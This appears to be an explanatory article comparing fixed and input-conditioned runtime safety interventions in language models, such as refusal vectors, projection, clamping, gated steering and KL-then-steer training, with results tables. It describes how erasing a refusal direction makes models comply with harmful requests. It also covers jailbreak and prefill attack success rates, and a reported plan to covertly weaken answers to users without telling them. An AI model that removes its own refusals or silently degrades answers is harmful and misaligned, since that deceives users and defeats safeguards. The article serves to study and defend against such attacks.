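# Fixed and input-conditioned runtime safety interventions in deployed language models

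## What runtime interventions change, and how the change can depend on the input

A runtime intervention is a safety measure that acts while a deployed language model processes a request. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are fixed by then, but the operator can still alter the intermediate numbers that the model computes on its way to an answer, or pass the request to a different model. Some interventions make the same change for every request. Others depend on the request and aim to leave harmless requests unaffected. The two designs differ in how much they reduce the model's abilities, how attackers bypass them, and how well an operator can foresee their effects.

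### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes this process. The model turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer combines its own result with the vector it received, so the results of earlier layers carry forward. The model uses the last layer's output to predict the next token, adds that token to the text, and repeats the process.

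An activation is the vector a model holds at one layer for one token. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. A 500-token reply therefore produces 16,000 activations, and an intervention can change any of them. Lee and colleagues list five places to intervene: the weights, the prompt, the token embeddings (the initial vectors), the activations and the decoding step that picks the next token. Most of the methods compared here work on activations.

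Editing activations makes sense only if they have some readable structure. The usual assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept such as sentiment or harmfulness corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of activations. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) survey the evidence in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* and find much better support for a weak version, in which some concepts are linear, than for a strong version in which all are. They also discuss the possibility that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so that directions overlap. If so, an edit meant for one concept may have side effects on others.

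Where the assumption holds, the tools are simple. A probe is a small classifier that reads activations, and the simplest kind measures how far an activation extends along one direction. A steering vector is a direction the operator adds to activations to shift the model's behaviour in a particular way. To find one for refusal, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024) ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They repeated this at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the vector that worked best on separate validation prompts.

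They did this for 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. When they erased the direction from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the models refused harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous. A vector that pushes a model toward refusing is called a refusal vector. The "single direction" in the paper's title may be an oversimplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate refusal directions for different sets of prompts. It treats steering along them as a test of whether they are relevant to refusal, which is a weaker claim than that they mediate it.

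### Refusals, jailbreaks and the errors of a safeguard

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful help. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it should refuse, and the attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain a harmful answer. Arditi and colleagues report that the open model Qwen 7B complied with 7% of the harmful requests in a standard test set when asked directly. Under GCG, an attack that optimises a separate prompt for each request, it complied with 79.5%. A success rate applies only to the attacks tested, so a low rate against a fixed list of old jailbreaks does not show how well the defence will work against an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of that defence.

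Many safeguards include a test that decides whether to act. The test can fire on a harmless request (a false trigger) or fail to fire on a harmful one (a missed trigger). With a given detector, a stricter threshold usually reduces missed triggers but increases false ones. Only a better detector reduces both. The right balance depends on how serious each error is. The AI company Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology queries blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It expected many false triggers and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

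Over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request, overlaps with false triggering, but either can occur without the other. The refusal vector that produced the yoga refusal was added to every request, so there was no trigger. A false trigger may also send a harmless question to another model, which answers it well.

The hardest harmless requests are benign neighbours, which resemble harmful ones in wording or structure. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built the tests in *PatchBench* around them. Starting from a harmful prompt that a model had answered, they generated five harmless prompts with the same scaffold and five that reuse its alarming words in an innocent setting, such as a question about which chemicals an arms-control treaty restricts. An average over everyday requests can hide needless refusals of such prompts. The steering methods they tested could leave a general knowledge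 score almost unchanged while the model refused many benign neighbours.

### Why operators act at runtime

A runtime edit leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the operator can remove it. Canesse and colleagues make the standard argument that retraining, the obvious alternative, can be expensive and may cause unintended changes in behaviour.

Runtime interventions also make it possible to serve several groups of users with one set of weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two models have the same weights. Fable has extra safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos lacks some of those safeguards and is offered to vetted partners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the company kept this arrangement in the November versions. If Anthropic had trained the dangerous abilities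 out of the model, it would have needed a second model for the partners.

Developers can also change safeguards after a model's release. In August 2026, about two months after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier on revised rules, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. The company argues that starting with a crude, broad classifier spared users a delay of weeks or months.

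A faster revision came in June. According to the original system card for Fable 5, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), safeguards would make the model less effective when someone asked for help developing frontier language models. They would do this by means such as rewriting the prompt, adding steering vectors or applying a small amount of extra fine-tuning, and the user would not be told. The flexibility that makes runtime measures convenient also makes them easy to hide from users. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers objected strongly to receiving deliberately weakened answers without notice, and that the company apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. By 11 June, two days after release, the system card described a visible hand-off to another model instead.

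A safeguard that sits outside the weights protects only the service that runs it. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that a determined and well-resourced state attacker might gain access to the model's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Anyone who downloads an open model can also run it without the intervention.

### How the change can depend on the request

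The simplest intervention adds a constant vector. Write $h$ for an activation, $v$ for the steering vector and $\alpha$ for a strength that the operator picks in advance. The edit is

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A fixed steering vector shifts every activation it is applied to by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the request. The effect on behaviour can still vary, since a small shift may make the model refuse a borderline request without changing its answer to a request for a recipe. Lee and colleagues object to applying the same shift indiscriminately, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which using one constant strength across varied inputs often gave poor results.

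Projection follows a fixed rule with a variable effect. It removes whatever part of the activation lies along a direction $r$ of length one:

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r.$$

The edit moves an activation that extends three units along $r$ by three units and leaves an activation with no component along $r$ unchanged. Arditi and colleagues used this operation to stop models from refusing.

Clamping adds a threshold. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far activations extend along a direction associated with a model's normal assistant character, and required a minimum value $\tau$:

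$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(v \cdot h - \tau,\ 0).$$

Above the threshold the minimum is zero and the activation stays as it was. Below it, the formula adds exactly enough of $v$ to bring the activation back up to $\tau$. They set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of a large sample of responses, so three quarters of that sample already met the requirement. (They call the method activation capping, although here it enforces a floor. Replacing "min" with "max" turns it into a ceiling.)

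Other methods explicitly make the edit depend on the input. Some use a gate, which is a test that switches the edit on or off. For example, Lee and colleagues' conditional activation steering (CAST) adds a refusal vector only if the activation is similar enough to a stored pattern. Other methods use a graded edit, which varies continuously in strength. Canesse and colleagues, who tested AdaSteer among other methods, describe it as scaling the edit by a signal of harmfulness.

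Two other approaches do not modify activations at runtime. First, developers can train a model to reroute its own processing when that processing starts to resemble the production of harmful content, as circuit breakers do. This is a training method, but it serves the same purpose as a runtime intervention and takes effect only on requests that trigger the rerouting. Second, a classifier can send a request to a less capable model, which is called fallback. Anthropic uses fallback for Fable.

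| Kind of intervention | What the operator fixes in advance | What varies with the request |
|---|---|---|
| Constant added vector | Direction and strength | Nothing about the edit |
| Projection | Direction to remove | Size of the edit |
| Clamping | Direction and threshold | Whether the edit acts, and how far it moves the activation |
| Gate | Test, direction and strength | Whether the edit acts |
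| Graded strength | Direction and a formula for strength | Size of the edit |
| Trained rerouting | The weights | How far the model's processing departs from its old course |
| Hand-off | Classifier and fallback model | Which model answers |

Clamping checks its threshold again at each token, whereas CAST, once triggered, keeps adding its vector for the rest of the generation. A "request" also includes more than the user's last message. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger one.

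### Why "static" is ambiguous

Researchers use "static", "fixed", "dynamic" and "conditional" inconsistently. Clamping, for example, uses the same formula for every request, yet Lu and colleagues call it a form of conditional steering. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) call it dynamic in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They used it to stop a coding model from cheating on tests, and contrasted it with uniform addition, which shifts every token by the same amount.

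In their classification of steering methods, Meek and colleagues put CAST in the same broad class as a constant vector, because the vector's strength is fixed once the gate opens. They put projection in a higher class because its size depends on the activation. A classification based mainly on whether harmless requests escape the edit would instead group CAST with the selective methods. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses "fixed" in another sense, criticising earlier methods because they typically move an activation in one step and treat every token position alike.

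Even the line between a runtime edit and a changed model can vanish. Suppose a weight matrix $W$ inside the model turns some vector $x$ into an output $Wx$. Projecting that output gives

$$Wx - r r^{\top} W x = (W - r r^{\top} W)\,x.$$

The right-hand side is what the model would compute if someone had replaced $W$ with $W - r r^{\top} W$ before deployment. Arditi and colleagues showed that making this replacement in every matrix that writes to the activations reproduces the runtime projection exactly. So an edit whose size depends on the request can have the same effect as a permanent change to the weights. A constant vector can also be built into the model, as a constant term in a layer. Changing a matrix cannot reproduce clamping, because the threshold makes the operation nonlinear.

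In the strict sense, a fixed (or static) edit applies the same change to every request, and an edit is input-conditioned if its presence, size or direction depends on the request. By this definition, the constant vector is the only fixed edit in the table. Projection and clamping are input-conditioned, even though their rules never change. A steering vector also becomes part of an input-conditioned intervention when the operator applies it only to selected requests, as Anthropic first planned for frontier model development.

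### Four example activations

A toy model with invented values makes the differences easy to calculate. Each activation in the model has two numbers instead of thousands. The first measures ordinary content, and the second measures signs of harmful intent.

| Request | Activation |
|---|---|
| Everyday request, such as a soup recipe | (2, 0) |
| Benign neighbour, such as a question about which chemicals a treaty restricts | (2, 1) |
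| Plainly harmful request, such as a blunt demand for a nerve-agent recipe | (1, 2) |
| Disguised harmful request, such as the same demand wrapped in a scene for a novel | (2, 0.8) |

The treaty question, the benign neighbour, shows more signs of harmful intent than the disguised request, 1 against 0.8, so any threshold on the second number low enough to catch the disguised request also catches the treaty question. Adding the first number does not help a linear probe, which can only draw a straight line between harmful and harmless. The disguised request lies directly between the two harmless requests, so any line that puts it on the harmful side also puts at least one of them there. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and a third number might well separate the disguised request from the treaty question.

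## Fixed edits that apply the same change to every request

A fixed edit adds a preset vector at a preset strength to the model's activations on every request. It takes one addition per edited activation and doesn't require checking whether a request is dangerous. But it makes the same change on harmless requests as on harmful ones, so whether a fixed edit is worth using depends on how much damage it does and how much of that damage the operator can undo.

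### Building a refusal vector

The method that Arditi and colleagues used to find a refusal direction is called difference-in-means, and it applies to other behaviours too. If $D_+$ and $D_-$ are two contrasting sets of examples, and $h(p)$ is the activation for example $p$ at one layer and one token position, the steering vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_{+}|}\sum_{p \in D_{+}} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{-}|}\sum_{q \in D_{-}} h(q).$$

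For a refusal vector, $D_+$ can hold harmful requests and $D_-$ harmless ones. Averaging cancels much of what varies within each set, such as topic, and keeps what separates the two sets, including accidental differences. If the harmful examples happen to be shorter, part of the vector may encode length.

The examples have to suit the model. Arditi and colleagues could contrast harmful with harmless requests because their chat models already refused the harmful ones. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) found in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* that this does not work on a model without safety training, because it agrees to both. They contrasted good and bad responses to harmful requests instead. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) also used pairs of responses in *Steering Without Side Effects*. For a request about how to hotwire a car,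 for example, one response is a refusal and the other is the start of an explanation.

The vector's length is the distance between the two averages, so adding it at strength $\alpha = 1$ moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one. Arditi and colleagues induce refusal by adding the vector at this strength, at a single layer and at every token position. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, do the same, adding the vector to each prompt token and each generated token. Stickland and colleagues edit layers 2 to 22 of a 32-layer model, with a separate vector for each layer.

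Cheng and colleagues also traced how a refusal vector works inside a model. When they froze the attention scores, which set how much each token draws on the others, steering performance fell by only 8.83%. This suggests that the vector works mainly by changing the information that passes between tokens, rather than which tokens the model attends to. About a tenth of the connections from the edited layer onward accounted for 85% of the effect. They could also set 85–96% of the vector's entries to zero and keep most of its performance. Much of the vector thus seems unnecessary for refusal, which leaves some room for reducing its side effects.

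### One dose for four requests

If the blunt nerve-agent demand is the only harmful example in the toy model and the soup recipe is the only harmless one, the vector is $v = (1,2) - (2,0) = (-1,2)$. Suppose the model refuses whenever the second number, which measures signs of harmful intent, exceeds 1.5.

| Request | No edit | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe | (2, 0), answers | (1.5, 1), answers | (1, 2), refuses |
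| Treaty question | (2, 1), answers | (1.5, 2), refuses | (1, 3), refuses |
| Blunt nerve-agent demand | (1, 2), refuses | (0.5, 3), refuses | (0, 4), refuses |
| Disguised demand | (2, 0.8), answers | (1.5, 1.8), refuses | (1, 2.8), refuses |

Every activation in a column has moved by the same amount. $\alpha$ must exceed 0.35 to stop the disguised demand, but the model refuses the treaty question above 0.25. The model answers the soup recipe request up to 0.75, so a test that used only everyday requests would find no over-refusal at 0.5. The edit still lowers the soup recipe's first number, which carries ordinary content, from 2 to 1.5, and the answer may get worse without becoming a refusal.

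### Removing a direction instead

Projection removes an activation's component along a direction. With the toy vector, whose squared length is 5, the formula is $h' = h - \frac{v \cdot h}{5}\,v$. The soup recipe moves from (2, 0) to (1.6, 0.8), and the nerve-agent demand moves from (1, 2) to the same point. The model loses the one distinction the vector encoded, and it answers both requests. The treaty question has no component along $v$, so it doesn't move.

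Erasing a refusal direction by projection disables a safeguard, so projection can serve as a safety measure only if it targets an unwanted behaviour. Arditi and colleagues apply the projection at every layer so that later layers cannot reintroduce the direction.

Projection also has no strength setting, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out, so it cannot produce a little more or less of a behaviour. It sets the component it erases to zero, which is not necessarily a natural value for that component. In the toy model, the soup recipe's component started out negative, so setting it to zero made the recipe look more harmful. The same paper reports that projection made one real model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested projection on four models that write out their reasoning before they answer. All four complied with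 more harmful requests, but refusal was harder to separate from general ability than in ordinary chat models.

### Linear gains and quadratic losses

Wolf and colleagues derive how alignment and helpfulness change with the steering strength, $\alpha$. Their vectors have length one before scaling, so $\alpha$ is the length of the vector the operator adds. They define alignment, $B$, as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is the probability of the correct answer to a question unrelated to the steered behaviour.

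The proofs concern the last layer, where the model scores every possible next token and exponentiates the scores to get probabilities. Wolf and colleagues assume that the vector changes the last layer's activation in proportion to $\alpha$. Any smooth function is almost linear for small enough changes in its input, and in their measurements on Llama 2 13B, the activation did change linearly when $\alpha$ was small.

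For alignment, they assume that steering raises the score of every aligned answer relative to every misaligned one by at least $\Delta\lambda\alpha$, where $\Delta$ is the margin separating the two kinds of answer and $\lambda$ converts the dose $\alpha$ into a change at the last layer. This is plausible because the vector comes from a contrast between the two behaviours. However, they checked only that the gap between the centres of the two groups grew with the dose on a few harmful instructions, whereas the proof requires the smallest gap between any aligned answer and any misaligned one to grow. An appendix relaxes the condition to allow some unlikely answers on the wrong side.

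Raising the relative scores by $\Delta\lambda\alpha$ multiplies the odds of an aligned answer by at least $e^{\Delta\lambda\alpha}$. Converting odds back into $B$ gives

$$B(\alpha) \;\ge\; \tanh\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\lambda\alpha + \operatorname{artanh} B_0\right),$$

where $B_0$ is the alignment without steering. (The paper's statement of the theorem omits the ½ that its proof produces.) The function tanh is an S-shaped curve, nearly straight in the middle and flat near −1 and 1, so "linear" describes only the middle. If $B_0 = -0.5$, the guaranteed alignment reaches zero at a dose of $1.1/\Delta\lambda$. If a jailbreak has made the harmful answer almost certain, with $B_0 = -0.99$, it takes $5.3/\Delta\lambda$, nearly five times as much. With a fixed edit, everyone else would get that dose too.

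In principle, applying the vector at a large enough strength produces an aligned answer to any attack, which Wolf and colleagues present as an advantage over prompting. The guarantee holds only for prompts where the vector still separates good answers from bad ones.

For helpfulness, they assume that the vector acts as random noise on unrelated questions, because nothing about it should favour a right answer over a wrong one. They checked this on the ten likeliest tokens for each question. The changes in these tokens' scores, relative to the correct answer's, followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution whose spread grew in proportion to the amount of the vector applied.

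It may seem that such noise should cancel out, because it raises some wrong answers and lowers others. The exponentials prevent this. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 60% and two wrong answers have 20% each, and the noise raises one wrong score by $x$ and lowers the other by $x$. The probability of the right answer becomes

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.2\,(e^{x} + e^{-x})}.$$

For small $x$, $e^{x} + e^{-x}$ is about $2 + x^2$. The linear terms cancel and a quadratic loss remains. At $x = 0.1$ the right answer loses about 0.1 percentage points, at $x = 1$ it loses 11, and at $x = 3$ it loses 47. The general result has the same shape:

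$$P(\alpha) \;\le\; \frac{P_0}{P_0 + c\,(1-P_0)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}k^2\alpha^2\right)}.$$

$P_0$ is the helpfulness without steering, $k$ measures how fast the noise grows with the dose, and $c$, which is at most ½, accounts for approximations in the proof. The bound can fail on questions where the noise pushes all the wrong answers in the same direction relative to the right one.

When $\alpha$ is small, the gain in alignment grows with $\alpha$ and the loss in helpfulness with $\alpha^2$, so weak steering can be worthwhile. When $\alpha$ is large, further increases improve alignment little, while average helpfulness falls to the level of guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options.

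Wolf and colleagues tested both predictions by steering Llama 2 13B away from harmful and racist answers, and its chat version toward them. In every case, a steering strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of the behaviour score, and it only moderately reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions in law, medicine and computing. Scores on a coding test were also highest when steering was near zero.

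The helpfulness theorem alone does not prove a loss at that dose. Because $c$ is at most ½, the theorem's upper limit on helpfulness starts above the true value and drops below $P_0$ only once $k\alpha$ exceeds $\sqrt{2}$. Wolf and colleagues fit values of $k$ between 0.33 and 0.66, so the theorem guarantees a loss only above a dose of roughly 2 to 4, depending on $k$. At smaller doses, the evidence for a quadratic loss comes from the measured curves.

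The linear trend in alignment is also an average over requests that respond differently. In the test with harmful instructions, the model always picked its most likely token, so each instruction switched between compliance and refusal at one particular dose. These doses differed between instructions, so the average changed steadily. Any single dose is therefore too weak for some requests and stronger than necessary for others. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, reach a similar conclusion from a simplified model of steering. They show that most words belonging to the target concept become more likely up to some strength and then less likely, as the output collapses onto a few tokens. The peak depends on the prompt, which they take as a reason to adapt the strength to the input.

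An operator also has to consider the mix of requests. Suppose a share $p$ of requests is harmful, steering gains $a\alpha$ on each of those, and it loses $b\alpha^2$ on each harmless one. The total, $pa\alpha - (1-p)b\alpha^2$, is greatest at

$$\alpha = \frac{pa}{2(1-p)b}.$$

If one request in a thousand is harmful instead of one in two, the best dose is about a thousand times smaller. It stays large only if the operator considers a harmful answer far worse than a spoiled answer to a harmless request, or if something reduces $b$.

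Applying the edit to fewer tokens is one way to reduce $b$. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reports that, in the open model OLMo 3 7B, steering only a short stretch at the start kept most of the control and preserved more general ability than steering throughout. In one example, editing only the last prompt token made the model open with "Sorry" and continue refusing without further intervention. The vector is still the same whatever the request is about, but it changes far fewer activations.

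### Training the model to tolerate the vector

A stronger argument for fixed edits is that training can remove much of their side effects. In KL-then-steer, the method Stickland and colleagues proposed in 2024, developers train the model with steering vectors switched on and penalise any change in its answers to ordinary questions. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another and is zero when they match:

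$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim V}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M_v(x)\,\|\,M_0(x)\big)\Big].$$

$M_v(x)$ is the next-token distribution of the model being trained on prompt $x$ with vector $v$ added, and $M_0(x)$ is the original model's distribution without steering. The vectors are made by contrasting unpleasant concepts, such as crime or anger, with benign ones, such as tennis or science, and their strengths vary randomly. One batch in eight has no vector, which helps the model keep its abilities when the operator turns steering off. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on 200,000 ordinary conversations took about 12 hours on one GPU.

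A model that steering no longer affected on any prompt would score perfectly on this loss. Stickland and colleagues found that steering still affected the trained model's responses to jailbreaks, and they attribute this to training on ordinary questions, which jailbreaks do not resemble. The operator still adds the same vector to every request, but the vector's effect now depends on the request. By the same logic, the training may protect unusual harmless requests less well. The study's helpfulness test, MT-Bench, has 80 general conversation questions and does not target such requests.

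The main results cover two kinds of attack. One set wraps requests in known jailbreak templates. In the prefill attack, the attacker supplies the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. "Preference-trained" models had ordinary fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, half of them about harmlessness. (The paper writes the strengths with a minus sign.)

| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreak success | Prefill success | MT-Bench |
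|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.25 | 19.5% | 88% | 6.24 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Original | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| KL-trained | 0 | 20.4% | 90% | 6.63 |
| KL-trained | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| KL-trained | 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |
| Preference-trained | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| Preference-trained | 0.125 | 13.4% | 80% | 6.17 |
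| Both kinds of training | 0 | 16.2% | 82% | 6.57 |
| Both kinds of training | 0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

Steering at strength 0.5 lowered the original model's MT-Bench score by 0.48 points, and the KL-trained model scored 0.38 points higher than the original at the same strength. At 0.75, 74% of prefill attacks succeeded against both models, but the original scored 4.67 on MT-Bench and the trained model 5.17. That gain recovers only about a quarter of the points lost to steering, so the training worked best at 0.5, the strength that did least against prefilling. The prefill test has 50 requests, so each one counts for two percentage points.

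Preference training without steering beat KL-then-steer at strength 0.5, with fewer successful attacks of both kinds and the same MT-Bench score. Stickland and colleagues therefore recommend adding steering to fine-tuning, and say that neither method brings jailbreaks near zero. According to the abstract, their best method prevents 44% of jailbreaks. In the table, the steered model with both kinds of training lowers the jailbreak rate from 20.3% to 13.5%, a reduction of a third.

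One round of KL training did carry over to a different vector, one against sycophancy (here, the tendency to adopt a wrong answer that the user suggests). At the same vector strength, the KL-trained model chose the user's suggestion 35% of the time, compared with 41% for the original model, and gave more correct answers.

Stickland and colleagues then tested whether a gate could replace the training. They steered only when Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, classified a prompt as unsafe. It classified every MT-Bench question as safe and flagged 70% of the prompts in the jailbreak benchmark, some of which were not clearly harmful. With this gate and a steering strength of 0.5, the original model scored 6.53 on MT-Bench with 20.0% jailbreak success. The KL-trained model without a gate scored 6.43 with 17.7%. Stickland and colleagues call the two comparable, which is fair for helpfulness,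 but the gated original model's jailbreak success was barely below the 20.3% measured without steering. Ungated steering had reduced the original model's jailbreak success by only one percentage point, and the gate removed most of that reduction along with the side effects. Adding the gate to the KL-trained model gave 6.63 and 19.2%.

The more recent *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) retrains a smaller part of the model, replacing one component of the edited layer with a trained substitute and leaving the rest unchanged. It trains the substitute to respond to steering toward a target behaviour, to keep other behaviours stable under that steering, and to match the original component when steering is off. The target behaviour was corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction. When steered with a vector fitted only for corrigibility, the original Gemma 3 4B complied with 42.46% of harmful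 requests from datasets not used in training. The modified model, steered with a vector fitted the same way, complied with 14.42%. For the 12-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 34.97% to 12.91%.

### Repairing the vector

Those compliance rates reflect how a vector meant for one purpose can also weaken refusals. *Steering Externalities* (2026) finds this even for a vector that makes a model format its output as JSON. An operator can try to correct the vector without changing the model. *OPIUM* (2026) optimises a vector so that the model's activations match the steered model's on the target behaviour and the unsteered model's elsewhere.

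Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, go further and argue that the damage comes from a separable part of the vector. They search for a direction $r$ of length one, remove it from the steering vector, and rescale the result to the original length:

$$\tilde v = v - (r \cdot v)\,r, \qquad v^* = \tilde v\,\frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert \tilde v \rVert}.$$

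The search rewards refusals of harmful prompts, subject to limits on how far the intended effect may change and on refusals of harmless prompts. When a candidate breaks one of the limits, the algorithm gives that limit more weight. The model's weights stay fixed, and the search takes about 90 minutes on one processor for the smaller models. (Li and Kasneci call their method CAST, but it has no connection with conditional activation steering.)

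Vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness were tested with six jailbreaks and with plain harmful requests. The table gives the average and highest attack success rates at strength 1.

| Vector added | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5%, worst 43.5% | 9.0%, worst 20.6% | 1.5%, worst 4.7% |
| Original vector | 35.0%, worst 63.5% | 26.8%, worst 59.5% | 12.5%, worst 51.2% |
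| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6%, worst 61.4% | 18.8%, worst 35.9% | 10.8%, worst 51.4% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7%, worst 29.5% | 7.5%, worst 20.3% | 2.3%, worst 8.3% |

Removing the standard refusal direction helped little, so the vector's overlap with that direction doesn't fully explain the damage. The repaired vectors had 104.9% of the original vectors' intended effect on the smaller Qwen model, 87.6% on the larger one and 112.6% on Llama. On a test of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, false refusals rose by at most 3.2 percentage points compared with the unsteered model.

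The repair matters even when an operator steers in the safe direction. Subtracting the power-seeking vector from Llama raised the success rate by 18.4 points for a jailbreak that forbids the usual refusal phrases. Subtracting the repaired vector instead left the rate 2.7 points below the unsteered rate.

The claim of separability needs some qualification, however. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits while repairing Llama's corrigibility vector, false refusals rose by 50 points, so the search can easily find directions that make the model refuse almost everything. The direction also differs from vector to vector. Removing the average of the directions learned for the three behaviours from a sycophancy vector cut the added attack success from 10.6 points to 4.7, while removing a direction learned for that vector brought attack success below the unsteered rate.

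Li and Kasneci report that no repaired vector raised attack success by more than 4.6 points, averaged over the three behaviours. But for corrigibility alone, at strength 1.5 on Llama, a repaired vector still raised one attack's success by 12.5 points.

The repaired vectors reduce general ability about as much as the original ones. At strength 1, the original vectors lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 5.6 to 6.8 points, and the repaired ones by 6.2 to 7.2.

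## Gated edits that a trigger switches on

A gated edit adds its vector only when a test of the request comes out positive:

$$h' = h + g\,\alpha v, \qquad g \in \{0, 1\}.$$

When the gate $g$ is 0, the model computes exactly what it would have computed without the edit, so harmless requests that don't trigger the gate lose nothing. This allows a much stronger vector. Suppose the gate opens for a share $t$ of harmful requests and a share $f$ of harmless ones. In the earlier calculation for a mix of requests, the gain shrinks by a factor of $t$ and the loss by a factor of $f$, so the best dose becomes

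$$\alpha = \frac{t}{f}\cdot\frac{pa}{2(1-p)b}.$$

If a gate catches 90% of harmful requests and fires on 2% of harmless ones, the best dose is 45 times larger than it would be without the gate, as long as it stays small enough for the formula to hold. The difficulty is then in designing the gate's test rather than the vector.

### How conditional activation steering works

Lee and colleagues' method, CAST, uses two vectors per layer. The behaviour vector is a refusal vector. To build it, they combined 100 everyday instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant answers, and recorded the activations over those openings. The condition vector represents the kind of prompt that should trigger the edit. For harmfulness, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, paired each with a harmless instruction from the Alpaca dataset, and averaged the activations over all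 tokens in each prompt. For both vectors, they centred the data and kept the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most.

At runtime, the gate projects an activation $h$ onto the condition vector $c$ and takes the cosine similarity between $h$ and its projection. This simplifies to

$$s = \frac{|c \cdot h|}{\lVert c \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert}.$$

Because of the absolute value, the score is 1 when $h$ points along $c$ or directly away from it, and 0 when the two are perpendicular. In practice, Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a tanh function. The gate opens when $s$ is above a threshold $\theta$ or, for some models and layers, when $s$ is below it.

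Lee and colleagues use a grid search to choose the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison. They score all the training prompts at every layer, try each combination, and keep the one with the highest F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of triggers that are correct, and recall, the share of harmful prompts that trigger the gate. For the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5, the search selected layer 8 and a threshold of 0.031. When the gate triggers, the method adds the refusal vector to layers 10 to 20, at a strength set by hand. The gate uses an earlier layer than the ones it controls, so its result is available before the model reaches them.

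The check runs only once, while the model reads the prompt. If the gate opens, the model adds the refusal vector at every later step. The check adds very little computation because it uses activations the model already computes, whereas the gate that Stickland and colleagues tried needed a separate safety classifier.

Lee and colleagues warn that the method is "highly sensitive to the choice of hyperparameters". Useful thresholds lay between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr, so an operator has to repeat the threshold search for each model. On Hermes, the gate for harmfulness fires when the score is below 0.048. Under this kind of rule, a prompt unrelated to the condition vector triggers the refusal by default.

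### Results on harmful and everyday prompts

The main test used 450 harmful prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and 500 harmless Alpaca instructions. Each cell gives the refusal rate on harmful prompts, then on harmless ones.

| Model | Unsteered | Vector always on | Gated vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8%, 0.0% | 100.0%, 96.4% | 90.7%, 2.2% |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2%, 0.6% | 77.1%, 46.0% | 69.8%, 1.8% |
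| OLMo 7B | 53.1%, 5.2% | 93.3%, 89.6% | 86.2%, 6.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8%, 0.2% | 99.3%, 94.8% | 88.2%, 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3%, 1.0% | 98.0%, 91.8% | 83.3%, 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7%, 3.0% | 84.4%, 80.6% | 86.7%, 3.2% |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8%, 2.4% | 99.1%, 98.6% | 83.3%, 3.0% |

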